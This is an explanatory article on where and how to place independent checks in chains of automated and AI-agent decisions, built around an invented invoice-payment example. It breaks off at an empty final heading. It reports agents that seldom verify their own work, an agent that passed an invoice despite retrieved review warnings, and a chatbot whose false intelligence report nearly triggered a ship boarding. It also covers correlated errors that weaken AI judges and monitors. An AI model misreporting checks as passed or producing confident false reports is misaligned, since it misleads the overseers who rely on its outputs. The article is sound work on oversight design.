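# Where to place independent checks between chained automated decision systems

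## Chains of automated decisions and where they join

In a chain of automated decisions, the output of each stage starts or shapes the next stage's action. A stage can be an AI model, an ordinary program, a tool or an office procedure. A junction is the handover between two stages. Such chains are older than today's AI. Trading firms have long let software turn a price signal into an order at an exchange, and benefits agencies have let a mismatch between two databases trigger a debt notice. Both kinds have failed expensively, causing trading losses and billing people for debts they did not owe.

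AI agents are now taking over some of the stages. Accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers, is a good example because the work is easy to picture and its mistakes can be measured in dollars. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) found that 58% of organisations were using or piloting AI in the department. The figure comes from a survey of 194 finance and payables leaders, which a payments company sponsored.

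### One invoice, five stages

In an invented example, a company that buys packaging receives an emailed invoice for $4,800 from its supplier. Reading software extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the bank account from the email. Matching software finds the purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy, and compares it with the invoice. An AI agent checks the result and approves the invoice, and a payment tool sends the money. The payment then updates the supplier's record, which is later used to set credit limits, the amounts the company will advance this supplier on future orders.

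Five stages make four junctions:

| Junction | Between | What crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Reading and matching | Supplier, amount, order number and bank account, as the software read them | A comparison with the purchase order |
| J2 | Matching and approval | The invoice data with a verdict, match or mismatch | The agent's decision |
| J3 | Approval and payment | An instruction to pay a sum into an account | A bank transfer |
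| J4 | Payment and supplier record | A report that the payment went out | A changed record and, through it, new credit limits |

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a product that covers the first part of such a chain. The software monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a human supervisor to review. It can also create a record for a new supplier, but that record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 later added order matching, including three-way matching, which compares the invoice with both the order and the record of what arrived.

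A company need not use five separate systems. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, procurement and payments can collapse previously separate financial controls into a single identity. Approving an invoice and sending the money are still two different acts, so the junctions remain, but they are harder to spot because no document passes from one desk to another.

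### Outputs that inform and outputs that trigger

Suppose the matching software produces the line "Invoice 311 matches order 2217, amount $4,800". A clerk who reads it on a screen may happen to know that half the boxes arrived crushed. If the same line goes to a program that pays whatever matches, it triggers a payment. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but only the clerk has a chance to notice when a line is wrong.

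A configuration setting can turn the first case into the second. In Microsoft's product, whether a supervisor reviews the draft invoice depends on the settings and on the agent's confidence in its suggestions, and Microsoft plans to make some compulsory steps optional over time. If a company switches a review off, the reading software works as before, but a misread digit can get further before anyone catches it. Reviews that stay on can also become ineffective. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that people who face repeated approval prompts sometimes tune them out, and if they approve without reading, the action goes ahead about as surely as it would through a direct connection.

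### Language models, tool calls and agents

The third stage of the invoice chain is an AI agent, and what an agent can do depends on the parts around the model.

A language model is a program that, after training on a large amount of text, produces new text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering analysis, explains that the model continues until it produces a token that ends the response. The model chooses each token based on its context window, the text available to it at that moment. A model from an outside vendor has no built-in knowledge of a company's purchasing rules or suppliers. If approval should depend on whether the packaging arrived, somebody has to put the delivery note into that window or give the model a way to fetch it.

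A language model produces only text, so to make a payment it needs tools, which are functions in other software, such as one that looks up an order and one that sends a transfer. In the process described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer tells the model which tools exist and what inputs each one takes. The model can then answer with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, in this case the sum, the account and a reference. The surrounding program receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Ordinary code therefore has control between the request to pay and the payment, and a developer can put a check there. This isn't normally possible for web search and a few other tools, because Anthropic's servers run the call and the customer's program learns of it afterwards.

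*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes how the surrounding program, called the orchestrating program, works. The program keeps a record of the user's request and everything that has happened since, and calls the model with that record. It runs any tools the model requests, adds their outputs to the record, and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer. Most developers now use "agent" to mean a model inside such a loop. *DUCTILE* adopts a similar definition, in which an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

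Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, in which a model chooses what to do next. The invoice chain as a whole is a workflow, since matching always follows reading. Its third stage contains an agent that might look up the supplier, search old invoices or message a colleague, in whatever order it chooses.

A workflow's diagram shows its junctions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, reports that many production systems model the work as a graph of model calls and tool calls, linked by the permitted transitions, and that developers can insert guards and approval steps at chosen points. An agent's junctions, however, appear only as it runs, so nobody can list them all beforehand, although calls to tools that the company itself runs still have to pass through the orchestrating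 program.

### Checks, gates and the commit point

A check is any procedure that tests a stage's output, before or after the next action. Both an auditor's sample of last month's payments and a line of code that rejects negative amounts are checks. A gate is a check that holds the next action until the output passes. The auditor's sample is not a gate, because it happens after the payments.

A gate is hard if the party it checks cannot override it, and soft otherwise. If the approving agent can release the payment without review by marking a request "urgent", the gate at J3 is soft, even if the company classifies it as hard in its policy manual.

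The commit point is the junction after which an action affects the outside world and nobody can fully undo it. In the invoice chain, this is J3. A wrong match caught before J3 can be corrected in a database, but after J3 the company has to ask a bank or the recipient to return the money. J4 comes after the commit point, but a supplier's record is still easy to edit. However, if the company pays an advance based on a wrong credit limit, that advance is a second payment with its own commit point.

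Actions past a commit point seem to make up a small share of what agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' systems. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. These figures are rough because they rest on a model's judgement of single calls out of context. Because the 0.8% is a share of calls, it also doesn't show how many chains include an irreversible action. An agent that makes 124 harmless lookups and then one irreversible payment has a share of exactly 0.8%, even though its chain ends in an action that can't be undone.

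### Where a check goes and what form it takes

Whoever designs the checks for a chain must decide where each check goes (J1, J2, J3, J4, or several of them) and what form it takes. At J3 alone, a fixed rule could compare the bank account with the one on file, a second AI model could reread the original email, or a clerk could telephone the supplier. A cap could halt all payments once the day's total passes some sum, or an auditor could look at a sample next month. The same form of check can also work at different joins, as with a rule that rejects any amount over $10,000, which would run equally well at J1, J2 or J3.

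The research suggests deciding where to place a check separately from what form it should take, though people often settle both at once ("have someone sign off the payments"). *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI workflow as a graph, much like the invoice chain, and separates the problem of which nodes to check from that of which kind of checker suits each node. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into when to intervene, who checks, and how the findings lead to a revision. "When" corresponds to place, and the other two to form.

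The placement of a check and its form each have their own effects. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment with a software-repair agent in which checks at selected steps brought a benefit that checks at fixed intervals did not. Zhang and colleagues compared different forms of check applied at nearly the same moment, when the agent treats its task as finished. Rejecting the work and telling the agent to continue raised the cost of a set of command-line tasks by 60 to 76%. Sending the work to a separate reviewing model, and then back for repair, raised it by 13 to 25%.

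### All four junctions, or none

The cautious answer to the first question is to check at every junction. Suppose the invented company receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 980 are correct, and a clerk at each of the four junctions spends four minutes on each invoice. The clerks would make 4,000 checks a month, taking about 267 hours, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs. If an invoice waits half a day for each clerk, the checks add two days.

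A check also stops some correct outputs, and the share it stops is its false alarm rate. If each of the four clerks has a false alarm rate of 3% and the alarms are independent, at least one clerk will stop 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5%, of correct invoices. That is about 112 invoices a month, compared with 29 for a single check. The number falls towards 29 if all four clerks stop the same odd-looking invoices. Someone has to investigate each stopped invoice before it can move on, and most of the suppliers affected are waiting to be paid.

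Real payables departments have little spare capacity to handle this. By Bartolini's benchmarks, the average invoice costs $9.90 and takes 11.6 days to process, and 19.9% of invoices become exceptions, which someone must resolve outside the normal flow. An exception may be a real error or a false alarm, and the exception rate does not separate the two. The leaders' most common complaints were slow approvals and high exception rates, at 48% each.

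Replacing the clerks with AI models shortens the wait but has its own costs. Ro and colleagues found that one check on one output could multiply the running time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. Those are the worst cases, and the model being checked was small and cheap, which makes any checker look expensive by comparison. They also found that extra checking sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing conflicting judgements. Zou and colleagues tried checking every step of two coding agents on 500 repair tasks. The cost rose to between two and four times the original, while the share of tasks solved rose by less than one percentage point at best and fell slightly in two of the four set-ups. Part of that cost came from generating alternative actions for the checker to compare, which a simple pass-or-fail check would not need.

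Without independent checks, a chain can pay a criminal even when every stage works as its makers intended. Suppose a criminal emails the company a copy of the packaging invoice with a different bank account on it. The reading software extracts the new account correctly. The amount and order number match the purchase order, so the agent approves the invoice, and the tool pays $4,800 to the criminal. The supplier's record now shows one more completed payment, which raises the sum that the company will advance next time. This kind of fraud is called business email compromise, and IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts reported losses for 2025 at $3 billion.

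Honest mistakes cost money too. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) covers a year in which Trustmi, a payment-security company, checked payments worth $240 billion. Errors that Trustmi says it stopped before the money left affected $1 in every $48. Duplicate invoices and duplicate payments made up about half of that value, and data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches a fifth each. Trustmi counted these errors itself and has an incentive to overstate them. Still, the invoice chain would let a duplicate through unless the matching software records which invoices it has already matched, because the second copy matches the order as well as the first did.

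A company also cannot count on an agent to check its own work unprompted. Zhang and colleagues found that coding agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2 to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files, counting any check made before the next edit or the end of the run. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for tracing an agent's failures to their source, gives an example from accounts payable. An agent handled a $45,000 invoice under an outdated written procedure that required no procurement review for that amount, although current policy required one above $25,000. The supplier's record carried a flag calling for the same review, and the purchase order listed procurement's approval as pending. The agent retrieved both warnings, but it noted that the supplier was approved and the amounts agreed, and counted the matching test as passed.

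## How an error changes as it moves down a chain

Suppose five stages each handle 95% of cases correctly, and a case comes out right only if every stage gets it right. The chain then handles 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of its cases correctly. About 226 of the invented company's 1,000 monthly invoices would go wrong somewhere. A chain of 20 such stages would handle about 36% of cases correctly. For five stages to reach 95% together, each needs to be right about 99% of the time.

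The multiplication rule is a useful warning to anyone who hears that every component of a system is "95% accurate", but it is a poor forecast because real chains rarely meet its assumptions.

### When the multiplication rule fails

The rule assumes that the stages fail independently, but a badly scanned invoice can cause errors in the reading software, the matching software and the approving agent. The chain gets 95% of invoices right if all five stages fail on the same 5%, and 75% right if no two stages fail on the same invoice. The rule's 77% is therefore close to the worst result five such stages can produce.

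A second check adds less protection when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a clerk and a second AI model each miss 10% of wrong invoices. Only 1% of wrong invoices get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same invoices, which is no better than using one check.

The rule also assumes that no stage repairs an earlier mistake. Matching software that receives a garbled order number may still find the right order from the supplier and the amount. Suppose each stage after the first repairs 30% of the errors it inherits. If c is the share of cases that are correct when they reach a stage, the share that are correct when they leave it is 0.95c + 0.3(1 − c). After five stages this gives 87%, compared with 77% from plain multiplication. However long the chain, the share never falls below about 86%, because at that level each stage repairs as many errors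 as it adds.

Finally, the rule counts all errors alike, so two chains with the same 77% can lose very different amounts of money. A misspelled street name in a supplier's address may never matter, but a misplaced decimal point that turns a $4,800 payment into $48,000 costs the company $43,200, as much as 900 overpayments of $48.

Handovers between systems change what an error looks like, and therefore how likely anyone is to notice it. The analysis so far covers only whether an error reaches the end of the chain, not how it changes along the way.

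### How an estimate becomes a fact

Suppose a digit on the packaging invoice is smudged. The reading software puts a 71% probability on $4,800 and 29% on $4,300. The database field for the amount holds only one number, so $4,800 crosses J1, the junction between reading and matching. The purchase order allows anything up to $5,000, so the matching software returns "match". The approving agent receives a matched invoice for $4,800, with nothing to indicate that a digit was smudged.

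The handover format had no place for the 29% chance of error, so it was lost without anyone deciding to discard it. If the software's probabilities are accurate, about 29 of every 100 readings with 71% confidence are wrong, and after J1 they look the same as clean readings. Adding a confidence field would help only if the next stage used it. A rule that accepts every reading above 70% would still mark readings at 71% and 99.9% alike as "accepted".

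Agents that exchange prose don't have these fixed fields, but they also lose information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a team of agents has to compress what its members know into messages. A word like "probably" is easy to drop from a summary, which reads better without it.

A US military intelligence report nearly had very serious consequences in this way. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report circulated across the military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

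The claim had started as a chatbot's answer. According to CNN's account, summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified signals intelligence to produce an answer about what the ship was carrying. The analyst went back to AI to write up that answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. This second step added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the answer look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

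According to the CNN text quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked deeper into the report. They went back to the source evidence, the original records on which the claim rested, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The check came before the commit point, which would have been boarding the ship, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the process guaranteed this.

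The story rests on four unnamed sources, and Schuler notes that neither the Pentagon nor the command involved answered CNN's questions. The chatbot's original answer is not public. It may have contained a caveat that was lost in formatting, or it may have sounded certain from the start. A better report template could preserve a caveat, but a wrong answer that sounded certain could be caught only by comparing it with the underlying intelligence. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors and said there was no joint standard for catching them.

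### Consumers nobody listed and corrections that pile up

Engineers knew about related problems well before chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, catalogues the long-term maintenance problems of machine learning. Two of them arise when one system's output feeds another.

Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run it. In the invoice chain, a colleague in another department might find the credit limits in the supplier records and build a tool that offers early payment to any supplier with a high limit. The payables team doesn't know the tool exists. If the team later changes how it calculates the limits, the tool will start making different offers, and no one will have warned its owner. The chain now has a fifth junction that the diagram doesn't show,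 and no one has considered whether it needs a check.

A correction cascade begins when a team needs a slightly different answer from the one an existing model gives. Training a second model to adjust the first one's output is quicker than starting again, and a third model may then adjust the second. Improving the first model can then make the final output worse, because the later models were trained to correct its old mistakes.

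Simple rules can do the same. Suppose the reading software always overlooks a $40 delivery charge, and the matching team adds $40 to every total to compensate. When the vendor fixes the reading software, every total becomes $40 too high, even though the first stage is now more accurate and the second is unchanged. Under the multiplication rule, improving a stage can only improve the chain, but here it makes every invoice wrong. A test of the new reading software on its own would show only the improvement.

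### What happened to 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a chain of four AI agents and tracked what happened to them, a method called fault injection. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. A researcher agent extracted figures from companies' official filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer judged the report. A program altered 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

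The paper illustrates this with a cost figure for Boeing. The researcher gives $71.2 billion, but the true value is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong number, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no source documents, finds the reasoning sound. By this point the error has grown, because the report also contains an explanation for an increase calculated from a wrong number.

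Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on every agent's output to see how visible the planted errors remained. One was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had to spot suspicious claims by reasoning alone. The other was a program that compared numbers with the correct ones.

| Output of | What has happened to the planted figure | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by number matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | It stands as a plain figure | 72.0% | 91.9% |
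| Analyst | It has entered a calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | It is part of a narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | It is part of an approved report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline in detection came early, with the largest drop for both detectors after the analyst's calculations and little change after the reviewer. In the final reports, 23.7% of the planted errors escaped both detectors, but 70.5% remained visible to at least one detector at all four stages. Some of the decline may have occurred because the writer left out wrong figures, which no detector could then find in the text. The published detection rates don't separate these omissions from errors that were hard to spot.

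Stronger models did better on the researcher's raw figures, but the best one tested, Qwen3.5-397B, still caught only 87.0% of the errors. The models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a shifted percentage often looks absurd, while a large company's costs could plausibly be 13% higher than they are. Newer models may well score higher, but a reader who has only the text cannot tell a plausible wrong figure from a plausible right one unless they remember the true value.

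A second experiment tested where checking helps most. It used the same four roles and the same kind of number-matching program as the check, this time with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as every agent. One condition had no check. In another, the check ran once, after the last agent. In the third, it ran at every handover and attached a correction for the next agent to use.

With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with checks at every handover. With no check, 26 of 140 reports were free of planted errors, compared with 28 with the end check and 96 with checks at every handover.

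The 60.7% figure contradicts the multiplication rule. Matching found 96.8% of the planted errors in the researcher's text, so more than a third of them disappeared later in the chain without any check, as later agents omitted some figures and corrected others.

The end check could only record an error, not correct or block the report, so errors had to survive at nearly the same rate as with no check. This makes the comparison between the end check and the other two conditions much weaker than it looks, and the result doesn't show how well a gate that holds back bad reports would work. In the first experiment, number matching still caught 67.1% of planted errors in the final text. A hard gate at that point might have stopped many reports, although somebody would then have had to redo them.

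Checking at every handover also made the reports less internally consistent. A model scored them 3.93 out of 5 for consistency, against 4.44 with the end check. Some of that gap is probably noise, because reports with the end check also outscored those with no check (4.16), even though the end check could not have improved anything. But some of it is real, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a check rejected a figure, the next agent dropped the figure without supplying the right one. Only one of the 266 rejected figures was correct.

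### Why the last check caught so little

The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar read the last figure as a sign that an error embedded in narrative is nearly beyond recovery. But all three percentages are shares of the full 346 errors, and by the third check most of those were no longer in the text. Dividing each figure by the share of errors still present gives a different picture:

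| Check after | Caught, of all planted errors | Still present in the text | Caught, of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | about 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | about 43% |

The last column is approximate, because the checks and the count of surviving errors may have treated some reformatted numbers differently. The decline is still real, and most of it happens when the writer turns calculations into prose. However, a check that finds roughly two in five of the errors that reach it is still useful.

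The table also shows that an error can be caught without being removed. The first check caught 75.4% of the planted figures, yet 70.2% remained in the analyst's output. The check attached a note to each wrong figure it caught and left the analyst to act on it, which the analyst evidently often didn't do.

The paper then applies the multiplication rule to the three checks' escape rates, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and predicts that 10.6% of errors survive. If the checks missed errors independently, they would together have caught the other 89.4%. They actually caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. The later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found, and nearly all the errors that got past the first check got past the others too. This is unsurprising because all three used the same matching method, so a figure in a format that the program could not read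 in one check was likely to be unreadable in the others.

Three other limits affect how far the results apply to a working chain. The planted errors were all wrong numbers, whereas an agent that overlooks a contract clause or applies an outdated rule leaves no altered figure for a check to match. Errors smaller than 5%, which may be common in practice, went untested. The most important limit is that the checks had the right answers to compare against. A company that already has a trusted list of correct figures can give it straight to its analyst and skip the researcher. The closest equivalent in the invoice chain is the supplier's bank account on file, but the company has no such record of how many boxes arrived undamaged.

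The experiment supports checking a claim while it can still be compared directly with its source. That is a reason to check early, although where to place a check also depends on how much harm each handover can cause.

### Errors along the way and errors in the result

In a more widely quoted result, Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. The success rates rule out reading the first figure to mean that a team of agents without a check fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

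The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks such as web browsing, financial analysis, planning and software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools and computing budget. Agents in the independent teams worked separately, and the system only combined their outputs. In the centralized teams, everything passed through a coordinating agent, which could catch a mistake before it reached the combined result.

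Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, centralized teams on 46.3% and independent teams on 37.0%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% compared with 53.4%), while centralized teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures, so they describe errors in the record of the agents' work, not in the final outcome. An agent that tries four wrong commands before finding the right one has made four errors and still completed its task, while another may fail because of a single error in the last line of its answer. Error amplification did not significantly predict success when the statistical analysis controlled for other features of the systems and tasks.

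The gap between 46.6% and 37.0% reflects more than the effect of unchecked errors, because with a fixed computing budget, each member of a team has less computing to use than an agent that works alone. Members of independent teams also work in parallel, so their results are weak evidence about a chain in which each stage builds on the one before.

The type of task mattered more than the averages suggest. Centralized teams beat single agents by 80.8% on financial analysis, where the work divides into parts that agents can do separately. On planning tasks, where every step constrains the next, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent, including the centralized teams, even though they had a coordinator to catch mistakes.

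## What makes a check independent

A second review of an invoice helps only if it can be right when the first was wrong. A check is independent if its mistakes have different causes from the mistakes it should catch, and if the stage being checked cannot override its verdict. This requires separate evidence, a separate method, separate interests and management, and the authority to stop the action.

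### Four ways to miss a wrong bank account

The criminal's copy of the packaging invoice is correct except for the bank account. Before J3, the handover from approval to payment, the company has a second AI model from a different vendor reread the email, with the power to block the transfer. The model finds the same account number in the same place as the reading software did, and passes the invoice because it has no separate evidence. A clerk who phones to confirm the account also lacks separate evidence if the phone number comes from the invoice, since the criminal could have changed that too. Calling the number in last year's contract would work. So would checking the account against the supplier's record, unless an earlier stage has already copied the new account into it.

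Separate evidence is of little use if the check misreads it in the same way. Suppose the supplier also posts its invoices on a web portal, and the company runs the same reading software on both copies of a genuine invoice. If the software mistakes a 1 for a 7 in the supplier's typeface, both readings will give the same wrong account number. A program that tests the check digits built into many account numbers would probably detect the error, because it relies on arithmetic rather than the shape of the digits. But it would still accept the criminal's account number, which is valid.

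A clerk who has the right phone number to verify an invoice may still skip the call if a manager judges the clerk by invoices paid per day. An instruction to clear the queue by Friday can have a similar effect on an AI agent, even though the agent has no bonus at stake. The instruction also affects the checking agent if both agents receive it.

Finally, the payment tool has to hold the payment until the clerk approves it. If a clerk who discovers fraud can only type a comment into the record, and the tool doesn't process comments, the payment still goes out. In a chain of AI agents, the orchestrating program can block any payment the checker rejects, whatever the approving agent writes afterwards.

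### What engineers and accountants already require

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software (IEEE, 2025), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 National Academies report on the space shuttle's flight software, describes the same three kinds. Technically independent checkers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it separately, in case it hides errors from both teams. Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to another organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot end an inquiry by withdrawing its funding.

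This scheme covers method and interests well but is weaker on the other two properties. Checkers with their own staff and tools can still work from the same requirements document as the developers, and then an error in that document gets past both groups. The scheme lets checkers decide which problems need action, but it has them report those problems to the developers and the system's management and gives them no explicit power to halt anything. Reporting may be enough for software that will fly in six months, but a payment that leaves in seconds needs a check that can block it.

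Accountants faced this problem in trying to prevent fraud. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that most businesses need their records to be correct more than secret. *Commercial Security*, a Cambridge teaching text, describes two of the resulting controls. A company can count its stock and money and compare the totals with its records. It can also separate duties so that no single person carries out a whole sequence of sensitive steps. In the invoice chain, whoever can add a supplier should not be able to approve payments to it.

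Separation of duties makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee has to find a willing accomplice. That protection weakens when two AI agents replace the employees. If both agents run on the same model, one forged email can fool them both without any collusion.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Two checks that each miss 10% of wrong invoices together miss between 1% and 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Safety engineers describe the cases in between with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from shared root causes. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as multiple failures from such causes.

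With a beta factor of 30%, each check's 10% miss rate splits into 3 percentage points that both checks share and 7 that each has to itself. Both checks then miss

0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0349,

or about 3.5% of wrong invoices. Out of 1,000, about 35 get through, compared with 10 if the checks were independent.

A third check of the same kind lowers the figure only to 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3.03%, and no number of further checks can push it below 3%. Making each check more careful also helps little. With two checks, halving the private misses of both, from 7% to 3.5%, still leaves 3.1%, while halving the shared misses instead leaves 2.0%. Spending on a second source of evidence will therefore often do more good than spending on a more careful second reading of the first source.

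The model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that a common cause disables every component in the group, whereas a clever forgery might fool two checkers out of three. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, provides a scored checklist about design and operation for estimating beta. A payables team could instead plant errors and count how many get past both checks. Beta may be high, since in Singh and Pawar's experiment three similar checks caught 76.9% of planted errors, compared with 75.4% for the first one alone.

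### Programs written separately that failed together

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then ran on a million random inputs alongside a trusted reference version.

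Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while the paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The programs shared some subtle faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but some programmers checked for only one of these. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The common faults examined at that stage all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that parts of the problem were difficult and that programmers who had never met made mistakes in the same parts.

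Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. They had tested one fairly small program and did not conclude that voting gives no reliability, only that it may give less than the independence theory predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points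 instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap in failures.

Across all possible trios of programs, a majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved far less on a typical program. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because two of their members had the same fault.

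### Language models that err alike

Separate programmers share a specification, and language models may also share much of their training text and perhaps their training methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Because of this overlap, a model serving as judge overrated models weaker than itself, since it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too.

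Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with 130 models and a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

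A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For those three, the result is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. That objection has less force against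 *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% there, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A payables department that buys its second model from another vendor should not expect that alone to make the two models' errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's own. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

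### When every vote rests on the same document

Even models whose training has nothing in common will err together if they are given the same false document. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect in an exact mathematical model, without running live agents. In the model, nine workers vote yes or no. In 90% of cases, each errs independently 20% of the time. In the other 10%, the shared evidence is bad and each errs 80% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of all cases, compared with 1.96% if the evidence were always sound.

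A company that can check only about a quarter of the verdicts might pick the close votes. With a verifier that errs 2% of the time regardless of the state of the evidence, this lowers the error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% when the same number of cases is checked at random.

The advice reverses when the bad evidence is more convincing, for example when it misleads each worker 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases, 900 are ordinary, and all nine workers are right with a probability of 0.8⁹, which gives about 121 unanimous correct verdicts. In the 100 with bad evidence, all nine are wrong with a probability of 0.9⁹, which gives about 39 unanimous wrong ones. Nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are now wrong. Checking the close votes leaves an error of 9.98%, worse than the 9.41% from random checks. Ranking cases by how much a check should help, which here means starting with the unanimous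 ones, lowers the error to 6.73%.

All of this depends on a verifier that the bad evidence does not fool. If the verifier always fails in those cases, checking every verdict produces an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checking. A model that rereads the forged email is a verifier of this kind. The calculation does not show how often real documents mislead agents this strongly, so a company would need to sample its own unanimous approvals to find out.

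### Checks that nobody carries out

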